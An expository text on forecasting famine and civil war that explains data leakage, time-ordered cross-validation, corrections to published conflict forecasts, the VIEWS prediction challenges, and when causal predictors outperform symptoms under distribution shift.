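Choosing predictors on the whole dataset leaks information from the test cases into the model, and cross-validating afterwards cannot detect this. If an analyst uses all 40 cases to pick the best of 1,000 useless predictors, then cross-validates a regression on it, its chance correlation of about 0.5 with the outcome will also hold in the test folds, because those cases helped to pick it. The predictor will seem to account for about a fifth of the variation in the left-out cases, although it would account for none in new ones.

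The same thing happens if the analyst runs a causal algorithm on the full table and cross-validates only the final model. Expert selection can also leak information from the test years, though less visibly. An expert who lists the causes of famine today knows which famines occurred in those years and may have learned some of the causes from them.

The way analysts handle missing data can also hide overfitting. They often impute missing values, which means estimating them from the values they have. If they impute the whole table at once, with the outcome as one of the columns, the estimates for a test row depend on the outcome that the model is supposed to forecast. An earlier version of the article, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), includes a simulation of this with 1,000 cases of war, 1,000 of peace and a single predictor that is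 one standard deviation higher, on average, in war.

With complete data, the best possible rule classifies about 69 percent of these cases correctly. If 95 percent of the predictor's values are missing, the best rule gets only about 51 percent right, barely better than a coin toss. But when Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the missing values in the training and test cases together, the measured accuracy of a random forest rose as they deleted more values.

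Random cross-validation folds put rows from the same episode in both the training and test data. With ten folds, a drought that fills 400 rows has about 40 in each fold, so about 360 are in the training data each time. A flexible model can match test rows to these by rainfall and prices and copy their outcomes, so its test score is little guide to how it would do in the next drought. Random folds also let the model train on months that come after the ones it forecasts.

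Analysts can prevent this by testing on whole periods, countries or episodes left out of the training data. Which of these they leave out should depend on what they want to claim. Kapoor and Narayanan count related training and test cases as leakage unless the claim is about cases related in the same way. An agency that wants to know how an ongoing drought will develop can fairly train on its earlier months, but if it wants warning of new droughts, it must test on droughts absent from the training data.

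### Nested cross-validation in time order

Two rules together close most of these leaks. The analyst tests only on periods later than the training data, and does all tuning in an inner round of cross-validation that never touches the test period. Suppose a team has monthly data from 2010 to 2024 and forecasts hunger six months ahead. To test its method on 2022, it takes these steps:

1. Set aside everything after July 2021, the month in which it would have forecast January 2022. The last usable training row pairs predictors from January 2021 with the outcome in July 2021, because later outcomes were still unknown.
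2. Within the remaining data, use 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 in turn as validation years, each time ending the inner training data in July of the year before.
3. For each validation year and each candidate setting, fill the gaps, balance the classes, select the predictors and fit the model on the inner training data alone, then score the forecasts for the validation year.
4. Keep the setting with the best average score. A setting can be a penalty, a number of predictors or a method of selecting them.
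5. Repeat the whole process with that setting on all the data up to July 2021, selecting the predictors again from scratch.
6. Forecast 2022 once, filling any gaps in its predictors by the rule learned from the training data, and compare the score with that of a persistence baseline that uses the same information.

The team then moves the cutoff forward a year at a time to test on 2023 and 2024, and averages the results. It selects predictors inside every round, never before the first split. As Neunhoeffer and Sternberg put it, every step of training belongs inside the training folds. Different rounds will often select different predictors, so the final score measures the method of choosing and fitting them rather than any one list. If the lists change a lot from year to year, the selection is probably picking up chance patterns in the data.

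Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, apply similar rules to forecasts of monthly battle deaths in 13,110 grid cells across Africa and the Middle East. To forecast December 2018, they use data that end 14 months earlier, in October 2017. They train only on rows up to August 2016, because the outcomes for later rows were not yet known in October 2017. They tune the model on five-year windows that slide forward through the data before the first test year.

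They also penalize overfitting directly. From each setting's average score on the validation folds, they subtract half the difference between that score and the training score. A setting that scores 0.90 in training and 0.40 in validation gets 0.15, while one that scores 0.45 and 0.35 gets 0.30 and is chosen.

When a model is tested in time order, each test year may contain only one or two new episodes, so the score depends heavily on those. Nested cross-validation also does not prevent a team from looking at the final score, changing the model and running everything again. After several reruns, the test years have in effect become tuning data.

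### Civil war forecasts and their corrections

Forecasts of civil war onset are the best-documented example of these errors. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) tested a random forest against three versions of logistic regression on 7,140 country-years from 1945 to 2000, with about 115 onsets and 90 predictors. It reported a cross-validated ROC area of 0.91 for the forest. On new data for 2001 to 2014, it reported that the forest predicted nine of twenty onsets and the regressions none.

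Neunhoeffer and Sternberg read the paper alongside its code and found that the score of 0.91 came from applying the tuned forest to its own training data. For the new data, the posted code drew 737 probabilities at random from the forest's forecasts for the old cases and compared them with the new outcomes. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then trained the forest on 1945 to 1989, which had 88 onsets, and tested it on 1990 to 2000, which had 28. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43 on the training years and 0.07 on the test years. A forecast without skill would get 0.015, so the forest had some skill, but most of its training performance was overfitting.

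Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in their reply, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, that a team member had posted the wrong code and data for the test on new cases and had since lost part of the originals. They rebuilt the test, got results similar to the published ones and stood by their conclusions. They also objected to splitting the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. That objection is fair, but a forecaster working in 1989 would have faced the same distribution shift.

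Kapoor and Narayanan examined the corrected code and found a leak that the earlier critics had missed. The program had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, using the outcome as one of the inputs. More than 95 percent of the test values were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no test values. The model's most important predictor was farm exports as a share of the economy. In the training data, the filled-in values of this predictor for war and peace cases were completely separate, whereas the original values overlapped heavily.

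This kind of leak favours the forest, because a decision tree can isolate a narrow band of values with two splits, while logistic regression can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily as the predictor grows. Here the leak inflated the scores of both kinds of model, but it helped the forest more than most of the regressions.

Kapoor and Narayanan then searched for other forecasts of civil war and found 12 papers that tested on separate data and shared complete code. Four had errors, and only those four claimed that complex models did better than logistic regression. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) had both reused the data that Muchlinski's team imputed. Muchlinski's team had cited both papers in their reply as support for their findings, but all three results shared the same flaw.

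The fourth paper, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), used predictors that contained the answer. One recorded whether another dataset listed a war onset that year, and another gave the war's duration, which was blank unless a war had begun. Few variables are closer in meaning to civil war, so semantic selection alone would not exclude them. The analyst must also check that each value would be available when making the forecast. A war can also lower other predictors, such as national income, so the corrected version used the previous year's values.

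The table shows scores before and after correction. They are ROC areas except in the last row, which gives accuracy. Where a paper tested several logistic regressions, the table shows the one with the best corrected score.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
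| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a test set with 95 percent of its values missing is a poor test of any model, so the first row is weak evidence about which model is better. The next two rows are more informative, since only about a sixth of the test values were missing. Wang's complex model keeps a lead of 0.01 in random folds. When Kapoor and Narayanan instead trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, its score fell to 0.77, against 0.80 for the regression. In the last row, a persistence baseline has an accuracy of 0.975, at least as high as that of every model in the corrected comparison.

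Results from small test sets also depend more on chance. Nine of the 12 papers reported no measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. In one of them, Blair and Sambanis's theory-based model had only 11 onsets in its test data, and its ROC area of 0.85 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. That range includes every ROC area in the table except 0.64.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a form with each model, answering 21 questions about possible leaks. They report that the form would have exposed the errors in all four papers, and that readers could not have found any of these errors from the text alone.

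Recent work on conflict forecasting often tests models on data from after the training period. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) holds out the latest 12 months of data, August 2024 to July 2025, and uses past VIEWS forecasts as the benchmark. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a model with VIEWS over four consecutive half-years in 2022 and 2023. The second comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because VIEWS published its forecasts before the outcomes were known and designed them for horizons of up to 36 months instead of six.

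### Forecasting the real future

The strictest test is to publish forecasts before the outcomes exist, since no one can then tune a model to fit them. The first of two VIEWS prediction challenges asked conflict researchers to forecast changes in the number of battle deaths. Most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025). Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

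The second challenge drew 23 models from 13 teams by its June 2024 deadline, according to PRIO, while Hegre and colleagues count 24 contributions. Each team forecast battle deaths for every month from July 2024 to June 2025, by country, by grid cell or both, using data that ended in April 2024. The teams gave probability distributions instead of single numbers so that a forecast could express a small risk of a large war. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) publicly described the models and scoring rules at the start of the forecast period, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance.

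The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. For each possible death toll, it takes the forecast probability of that many deaths or fewer, then subtracts 1 if that happened or 0 if more people died. The score is the sum of the squared differences. A forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 100 deaths scores 1 if nobody dies and 81 if 100 people do. A forecast that is certain of no deaths scores 0 in the first case and 100 in the second.

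The organizers compared the models with four simple benchmarks. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists the 2018 to 2023 country-level scores for 16 submitted models.

| Forecast | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 | Submitted models that did better |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own deaths in each of the past 12 months, as equally likely outcomes | 49.4 | 6 of 16 |
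| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 10 of 16 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 10 of 16 |
| The last observed value, with some random variation | 158.2 | 13 of 16 |

The best submitted model scored 44.9, 9 percent better than the strongest benchmark. Three models from one team scored in the millions, so they must sometimes have forecast impossibly high death tolls.

How good a model looks depends heavily on the baseline. Most models beat a persistence baseline that repeats the last observed value, but that baseline was easy to beat in these years. In 2023 it scored 679, far worse than the 54 scored by a forecast of no deaths. A gap that large is possible only if the last observed values were far above what followed, so that the baseline carried a few extreme months through the whole next year. The 12-month benchmark avoids this by spreading its forecast over a year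 of past values.

The rankings changed once the models had to forecast events that had not yet happened. In PRIO's standings for February 2025, partway through the forecast period, the 12-month benchmark ranked first for both countries and grid cells. A model by the political scientist Patrick Brandt was close behind at the country level. A model of the same type from his team had scored 132 on the 2018 to 2023 data, more than twice as bad as forecasting no deaths anywhere.

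The teams had access to the outcomes for 2018 to 2023 while developing their models, which may explain part of the difference. But the scores also depend on very few wars. Nine of the ten largest monthly errors of the no-deaths benchmark came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. A ranking based on less than a year of data can easily change when one war escalates or ends.

The 12-month benchmark can also rank first without being useful for early warning. For a country with no battle deaths in the past year, it gives a 100% probability of no deaths, so it can never predict a new war. The organizers added it after the challenge had begun and did not use it to score the entries.

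Some complex models do seem to beat simple ones. Mittermaier and colleagues, who ranked just behind the benchmark at the grid level in February 2025, report that their models beat the benchmarks on three measures with very few exceptions. The score differences were small, partly because more than 99 percent of grid cells have no deaths in a typical month, so a forecast of zero is almost always right. When they compared only countries and years with some violence, their models were clearly better.

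*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that a neural network and an earlier VIEWS model both clearly beat a forecast of no change in a test on past data, except partly on the Brier score. The neural network used only past violence, with no political or economic predictors, yet had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the VIEWS model. Past violence probably predicts so well because, as Mittermaier and colleagues suggest, it reflects many causes that have already led to fighting but that no dataset measures.

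## The argument for causal predictors

The case for choosing predictors by cause rests on two claims about how it reduces errors on new cases. The first is that outside knowledge shortens the list of candidate predictors, so a model has fewer chance patterns to fit. The second is that an outcome's relation to its causes stays the same when circumstances change, so a model built on causes keeps working under distribution shift. The two claims are easy to confuse, but only the first concerns overfitting. The second would matter even to a forecaster with unlimited data, whose model could not overfit.

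### Shorter lists and stable relations

With 40 independent cases, cutting the list from 95 useless candidates to 10 lowers the strongest correlation expected by chance from about 0.42 to 0.29. This works only if the analyst chooses the 10 without looking at the outcomes, so an algorithm that searches for causes in the same 40 cases does not give this protection. Any 10 predictors chosen this way would protect equally well, whether or not they are causes. With expert knowledge, more of the 10 will be useful, but any predictor related to the outcome can be useful, including a symptom such as skipped meals.

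Janzing calls estimating a relation from limited data and working out what would happen if someone changed the predictors "two entirely different problems". More data of the same kind improves the estimate but does not reveal the effect of changing the predictors. He also shows that ridge and lasso can reduce error in both problems, but only under strong assumptions about how hidden common causes act on the predictors and the outcome.

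The two claims also differ on when causal selection should help. If it helps by shortening the list of predictors, the gain should appear on new episodes under unchanged conditions and shrink as episodes accumulate. If it helps by choosing predictors with a stable relation to the outcome, the gain should appear only when conditions change, and more data from the old conditions will not remove it. A single test score from a later period cannot separate the two gains.

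### Four meanings of "causal"

Forecasters use the word "causal" in at least four ways.

| Meaning | Basis for calling A a cause of B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | A specialist or a theory names A as a cause | A famine analyst lists conflict and food prices |
| Causal statement | A text contains a sentence saying that A causes B | A news report blames locusts for hunger |
| Granger causality | Past values of A improve forecasts of B beyond B's own past | Drought reports improve a forecast of hunger three months later |
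| Effect of an intervention | Changing A, and nothing else directly, would change B | Cheaper food would move people out of phase 3 |

When experts and journalists make causal claims, they usually mean that an intervention would have an effect, although they can be wrong about it. Granger causality concerns prediction instead. Weather forecasts improve predictions of rain beyond what past rain offers, so they Granger-cause rain, but editing the forecast would not change the weather.

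Statisticians write do(X = x) when a predictor X is set to the value x by intervention, rather than observed to have it. Districts observed to receive food aid usually have more hunger than other districts. But if an agency sent aid to a district chosen at random, which is do(aid), hunger there would probably fall.

The label "causal feature selection" adds to the confusion. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) uses "causal features" for a set that includes the outcome's effects as well as its causes. It also describes a method, based on Granger's idea, that ranks each predictor by how much a model's error rises without it. This measures how useful the predictor is to that model, so a symptom of the outcome can rank first. A paper that reports success with causal features may therefore have kept predictors that strict causal selection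 would remove.

Any of the four meanings of "cause" can be used to shorten a list of predictors. Only the meaning based on the effect of an intervention supports the claim about stable relations, because that claim is about what happens when something changes the predictors.

### Parents, symptoms and the Markov blanket

A structural causal model makes the intervention meaning exact. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and some noise. The direct causes are the variable's parents. A small model of hunger might have these equations:

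- Food prices depend on the harvest, plus noise.
- Hunger depends on food prices and conflict, plus noise.
- Skipped meals depend on hunger, plus noise.
- Clinic admissions for malnutrition depend on hunger and on the number of clinics, plus noise.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others in place. If the government caps food prices, the cap replaces the price equation, but hunger still depends on prices and conflict in the same way. This is the formal version of the claim that the relation between an outcome and its causes is stable.

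In this model, food prices and conflict are the direct causes, or parents, of hunger, and the harvest is an indirect cause. Skipped meals and clinic admissions are effects of hunger. The Markov blanket of hunger consists of its parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. Once a model has the whole blanket, no other variable in the system can improve its estimate of hunger. The harvest, for example, adds nothing if prices are known. The number of clinics belongs to the blanket because it affects admissions, even though it has no influence on hunger in this model. A rise in admissions is weaker evidence of hunger when new clinics have just opened.

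When conditions do not change, the best predictor of hunger uses its symptoms as well as its parents. The noise in the hunger equation stands for everything that affects hunger but has no column in the table, such as money sent home by relatives abroad. Skipped meals carry information about that noise because they respond to hunger whatever its cause, while prices and conflict carry none.

A forecast made in January for June cannot use June's skipped meals, only January's. Those are a symptom of January's hunger, which is a cause of June's hunger. If January's hunger were measured exactly, data on skipped meals would add little. But IPC phases are coarse, and FEWS NET updates its projections only every four months, so a new report of skipped meals can add information that the last classification lacks.

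### A symptom that becomes unreliable

A small example shows what a forecaster gains and risks by using a symptom of the outcome as a predictor. Let the outcome be Y = X + e, where X is a cause and e is noise, and let the symptom be S = Y + u, where u is reporting noise. X, e and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster has enough data that overfitting doesn't affect the results.

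A model with only the cause forecasts X. Its error is e, so its average squared error is 1. A model that also has the symptom can use S − X, which equals e + u and is therefore a noisy measurement of e. Since e and u have the same variance, the best guess of e is half of S − X, and the forecast becomes X + (S − X)/2. The error is then (e − u)/2, and its average square is 0.5, half that of the model with only the cause.

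Suppose that after training, the reported symptom shifts upward by d, for instance because an agency rewords its survey question and people report more skipped meals at the same level of hunger. The forecast that uses the symptom is now too high by d/2, which adds d²/4 to its average squared error. The forecast that uses only the cause still has an average squared error of 1.

| Shift in reporting (d) | Cause alone | Cause and symptom |
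|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 |

Predicting from the cause alone is more accurate only when d exceeds √2, about 1.41 standard deviations of the noise. If that standard deviation is 5 percentage points of a district's population, the new survey question has to move the reports by about 7 points before leaving out the symptom improves the forecast. Google's change to its search suggestions was probably a shift of this kind, because flu searches are a symptom of flu.

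If the cause itself shifts, for instance because food prices rise further than ever before, both forecasts keep their old errors, provided that the relation remains linear. But if something new that the data don't record, such as a blockade, raises the outcome by c, the forecast with the symptom does better. Its error is 0.5 + c²/4, while the forecast from the cause alone has an error of 1 + c². For c = 2, these are 1.5 and 5. The symptom helps because it rises with the outcome, even when the reason for the rise is missing from the data.

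*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) makes the same point about medicine. Predicting a disease from its causes is a different task from predicting it from its symptoms, and a forecaster needs to know which part of the causal graph a shift affects. Even rough knowledge of the graph can help an agency decide whether to use survey answers as predictors. It has a reason to drop them if it expects its surveys to change, and to keep them if it expects new kinds of crisis.

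### Causes as the safest choice

The theoretical argument for causes concerns the worst case, because forecasters do not know in advance how large a shift will be. In the example, suppose the forecast is X + w(S − X), where w is the weight on the symptom. Its average squared error is (1 − w)² + w² + w²d². If the shift d can be any size, this error has no upper limit unless w = 0, when it is always 1. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error therefore uses only the cause.

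This result holds much more generally. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, shows that in a linear model the causal weights minimize the worst-case error over all changes in circumstances that neither act directly on the outcome nor alter how the causes produce it. He traces the idea that causes give stable relations to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the causal model is the only solution in the linear case if interventions can change every variable except the outcome by any amount.

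Changes of unlimited size are rare in practice. If the forecaster knows that d will not exceed some limit D, the weight on the symptom that minimizes the worst-case error in the example is 1/(2 + D²). The worst-case error is then 1 − 1/(2 + D²), which is always below the error of 1 from dropping the symptom. With D = 2, the weight is 1/6 and the worst-case error is 0.83, compared with 1.5 if the weight stays at 1/2. A model trained on many places where reporting differs with a variance of 4 would learn the weight of 1/6 without any causal knowledge, but training on only a few places would give a poor estimate of how much reporting varies.

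*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) turns this compromise into a general method. The method uses data from two environments, such as two periods or two regions, and a penalty that the analyst can raise from zero. At zero, it is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As the penalty grows, the weights approach a solution that depends only on how the two environments differ. At each setting, the forecast has the smallest worst-case error over a range of new conditions, and the range widens with the penalty.

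The new conditions in that range extend the differences between the two training environments, so if both used the same survey question, the method gives no protection against a change in its wording. Berarducci and colleagues need only weak assumptions for their guarantee, and they keep it separate from any claim about causes. The limiting weights are causal only if further conditions hold, including that the average outcome for given values of its causes is the same in both environments.

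Causal predictors can also have lower error on average, not just in the worst case. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) analyse a symptom of the outcome whose strength as a signal varies at random between settings. When the strength averages zero, so that the symptom rises with the outcome in some settings and falls in others, a regression on the pooled training data always has a larger average error in new settings than one that uses only the stable predictors. When the average is not zero, the stable predictors still have the lower average error if the strength varies enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot show whether a relation will hold in an unobserved setting.

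A predictor can also be stable without being a cause. A symptom whose reporting never changes is as safe to use as a cause, and dropping it only loses information. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the task is to predict how helpful readers will find a product review, regardless of whether it is positive. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model that ignores everything enthusiasm affects must also ignore length, even though length may be useful for every product. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives an example in which using every stable predictor is not the most robust choice.

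### Finding causes through invariance

If causes give stable relations, an analyst can look for stable relations in order to find causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Divide the data into environments in which conditions differed. Bühlmann suggests countries, or consecutive blocks of time.
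2. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, and fit a regression with each.
3. Test whether each regression holds equally well in all environments. A quick version of the test compares the average and the variance of the errors in each environment with those in the rest of the data.
4. Discard the sets that fail the test, and keep only the predictors that appear in every remaining set.

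With a test at the 5 percent level, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every predictor on the final list is a cause. The full set of parents has a stable relation with the outcome, so it passes the test at least 95 percent of the time. When it passes, any predictor that appears in every surviving set must be one of the parents.

The method may find few causes or none. The table shows its results for the example with cause X and symptom S, treating two periods as the environments and assuming enough data to detect every difference.

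| What changed between the periods | Sets that pass | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| The cause and the symptom's reporting | X | X |
| Only the cause | X; X and S | X |
| Only the symptom's reporting | Empty set; X | None |
| Nothing | All four sets | None |

The method can find the cause only if the cause itself changed. With a single environment, the final list is always empty, barring test errors. Peters and colleagues consider this a strength because the method makes no causal claim that the data cannot support.

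This method is hard to apply to hunger or war. The number of predictor sets to test doubles with each added predictor, so 20 predictors give about a million sets and Henningsen's 95 give about 4 × 10²⁸. When there are many predictors, Bühlmann recommends screening them first with an ordinary regression, but with few episodes the screening can pick up chance correlations. The test also needs independent cases. If an analyst treats 400 rows from one drought as 400 cases, the test will find differences between periods that are only noise, and it may reject the true causes. If the analyst counts each episode as one case, there may be too few cases to reject any set, and the final list of predictors will be empty.

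Analysts may divide the data into environments by year, region, or any other variable that the outcome does not affect, but not by whether a famine occurred that year. The method also assumes that no hidden variable drives both the predictors and the outcome, and that nothing acts on the outcome from outside.

Forecasts from a correct but incomplete list of causes can be poor, because the relation between causes and outcome is only guaranteed to be stable when all the direct causes are included. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent causes and noise, each with a variance of 1, and only one of the causes changed between the training periods. The method may then return only that cause. If the other cause shifts by t in the future, the model's expected squared error is 2 + t², which grows without limit as the shift grows. Leaving out a cause can still help if its effect is too weak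 to estimate well. The rule that dropping an effect below 0.16 improves forecasts with 40 cases still holds when the predictor shifts, because the shift multiplies the error from omitting the effect and the error from estimating it badly by the same factor.

### When policy changes the relation

A policy can also change how causes produce the outcome. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Their equations described how people spend, invest and set prices. These decisions depend partly on what people expect, and their expectations depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the behavior that the equations describe, and a model fitted under the old policy gives wrong answers about the new one.

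His best-known example concerns inflation. In his model, sellers see the price in their own market but do not know whether a rise reflects demand for their product or a general rise in prices. When inflation is higher than they expected, they partly mistake it for higher demand and produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. As long as people expect 2 percent inflation, a year with 4 percent inflation has output 1 percent above trend, and the records show a dependable relation between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4 percent permanently, people come to expect it, and output returns to trend.

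Choosing predictors by cause would not have prevented this mistake, because unexpected inflation raises output in the model. The missing predictor is expected inflation, which stayed the same throughout the records, so no analysis of them could have shown its effect.

Lucas thought his argument was fundamental for comparing policies but mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly. He allowed for exceptions, such as a temporary tax that changes spending at once. He did not discuss aid sent in response to a forecast, but such aid is probably another exception, since it is meant to change the outcome within months.

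Suppose 100 districts have a severe drought, and 80 of them would fall into crisis without help. An agency acts on a forecast of this, sends aid to all 100 and prevents half of the crises, so 40 districts fall into crisis. An evaluation would find that the forecast of 80 percent was double the observed rate, although it was right about what would have happened without aid. If the agency trains its next model on these records, the model will put the risk after a severe drought at 40 percent. If aid then stops because the budget shrinks, the risk will return to 80 percent, twice the model's forecast. Rainfall is a cause of hunger throughout, but the forecast fails because aid acts directly on the outcome, which violates one of the conditions for a stable relation.

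Adding aid as a predictor is the natural remedy, but agencies send aid where they expect the most hunger, so aid may appear to make hunger worse in a regression. Lucas thought analysts could predict how people would respond to a policy only if it followed a rule everyone understood. A scheme that releases money at a fixed threshold, like OCHA's for drought in El Salvador, is therefore easier to build into a model than aid that officials allocate case by case.

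### Causal knowledge with few cases

The results on worst cases and stable relations mostly assume unlimited data. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when data are limited and causal knowledge is incomplete. The forecaster has many cases from the old conditions and a small number, n, from the new ones, all with known outcomes. The forecaster does not know which predictors have a stable relation with the outcome, but has a list of candidate sets of predictors. The forecaster fits a linear model to the old data for each set, then uses the n new cases to decide which models to trust.

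How well this works depends on what Kostin and colleagues call risk margins. A predictor set's margin is its error in the new conditions minus the error of the best set on the list. In the example with one cause and one symptom, a reporting shift of 3 gives an error of 1 for the set without the symptom and 2.75 for the set with it, so the set with the symptom has a margin of 1.75.

Small margins take more cases to detect than large ones. Suppose one of two models is close to the best possible linear forecast and the other has a margin of Δ. Their forecasts then differ by about √Δ on a typical case, and the chance error in comparing them on n cases is about √(Δ/n). This error is smaller than Δ only if Δ is larger than about 1/n. Having more candidate sets increases the risk that a bad one does well on the new cases by luck, as when picking the best of many useless predictors. Kostin and colleagues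 prove that margins of the order of ln(M)/n are large enough to detect, where M is the number of candidate sets.

They also prove that when the margin is below about 1/n, no method can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to the margin, even with only two sets and unlimited old data. They leave open whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists. When margins are tiny, a wrong choice adds little error, so causal knowledge helps little.

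Knowing which predictors are causes shortens the list of candidate sets as well as helping to find stable relations. Suppose there are 10 predictors and 40 new cases. With no causal knowledge, all 1,024 sets of predictors are candidates, and ln(M)/n, where M is the number of candidate sets and n the number of new cases, is 0.17. If the forecaster knows that five of the predictors are causes that must stay in, 32 sets remain and the figure falls to 0.09. With 95 predictors and all sets allowed, it is 1.65. The margins needed are these figures times a constant that the theory does not specify, so only the comparison between the figures is meaningful.

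Choosing the model with the smallest error on the new cases is less efficient, and generally needs margins of the order of √(ln(M)/n). The method of Kostin and colleagues first splits the new cases in half. It fits a fresh model to one half and discards every old model whose forecasts are too far from the fresh model's. If none are left, it uses the fresh model. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining models into a weighted average, discards those far from the average, and repeats this until no more drop out. The discarded models no longer count towards M in the main part of the error.

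Large shifts favour causal knowledge because they widen the differences in error between sets of predictors. In linear models where a shift adds a fixed or random amount to some variables but not to the outcome, sets with a stable relation to the outcome keep their old error, while the error of nearly every other set grows with the square of the shift. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that has two causes and two symptoms. Both causes and one symptom shift by t, while the other symptom stays reliable.

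| Predictors | Error in the new conditions | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the reliable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The model with all four predictors does best until t reaches about 1.22. At t = 3, it has a margin of 0.83, which a forecaster can detect with a few new cases. The margin between the causes alone and the causes with the reliable symptom stays at 0.5 however large the shift is. A large shift therefore helps a forecaster rule out the unreliable symptom, but not discover that the reliable one is safe to keep.

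In simulations of this example, causal knowledge made the most difference at medium shifts. At those shifts, the method did worse than the best stable model when it had only four new cases, and the gap generally grew with a longer list of candidates. With eight new cases, the gap was much smaller. At large shifts, the method reached an error close to 0.5 with every list, even the one containing all possible sets, because a few known outcomes from the new conditions had replaced the causal knowledge. Without any such outcomes, the forecaster would have had to rely on knowing the causes.

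Kostin and colleagues also tested the method on real data. One test used a laboratory device that sends light through filters to sensors and has a known causal structure. After a strong shift, the model trained on all predictors in the old conditions had the largest error. Invariant causal prediction did better, and the new method did better still with few new cases. In data on gene activity, where many causes are unmeasured, no set of predictors passed the invariance test, so the method had to start from all 512 sets.

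Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that models that use every predictor often beat invariant models on realistic benchmarks, as a comparison across 16 prediction tasks also found. They explain that the old data seldom vary enough to identify the stable predictors, and that the stable predictors may forecast poorly in the particular conditions that arise.

Their guarantee also requires at least as many independent new cases as predictors, and somewhat more in practice. This is hard for an agency facing a new drought to meet, because it has no outcomes from the drought at first, and the first forty districts to report may count as only one or two independent cases.

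## Choosing predictors by meaning: news reports and food crises

An agency that has no outcome data yet from a new drought has to rely on what people already know about the causes of hunger, and much of that knowledge appears in newspapers. Journalists who write about hunger usually mention what led to it, sometimes months before any statistics record it. In *Predicting food crises using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) used software to pick out words that news reports connect with hunger. They counted how often those words appeared alongside each district's name and trained a random forest to forecast the district's IPC phase from the counts.

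Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2021) wrote in *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams*, an earlier version of the work, that choosing causally grounded news indicators "addresses the risk of overfitting" when forecasters of policy outcomes have little data. They left that claim out of the 2023 article, where they call the indicators predictive, valid and interpretable. The forecasts are much better than those of earlier models, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from how the team chose its predictors.

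### From 13 phrases to 1,949

The team worked with 11.2 million English-language articles from 5,421 news sources, published between 1980 and 2020, about the 37 countries for which FEWS NET publishes phases. It built its list of phrases in four steps:

1. **Seeds.** The team chose "food insecurity", "hunger crisis" and "famine" by hand and added the 100 phrases closest to them in meaning. It measured closeness with word embeddings, which give each word a position in space so that words used in similar contexts lie near each other. Later it found that the 13 most frequent of these 103 seeds led to the same results as the full set, and kept only those.
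2. **Cause-and-effect sentences.** A parser, a neural network that labels the parts of a sentence by their role, searched the articles for sentences with a cause, an effect that contains a seed, and a linking expression from a standard list. From a sentence warning of famine in a county where floods and pests had destroyed the crops, it picked out "floods" and "pests". This step produced 1,062 phrases of one to three words.
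3. **Expert literature.** The same parser found 149 more phrases in 93 books and studies on the causes of hunger, which brought the total to 1,211.
4. **Expansion.** The parser had found "terrorism" but not "terrorist". To fill such gaps, the team added 738 phrases from the news that were close in meaning to those already on the list, for a total of 1,949.

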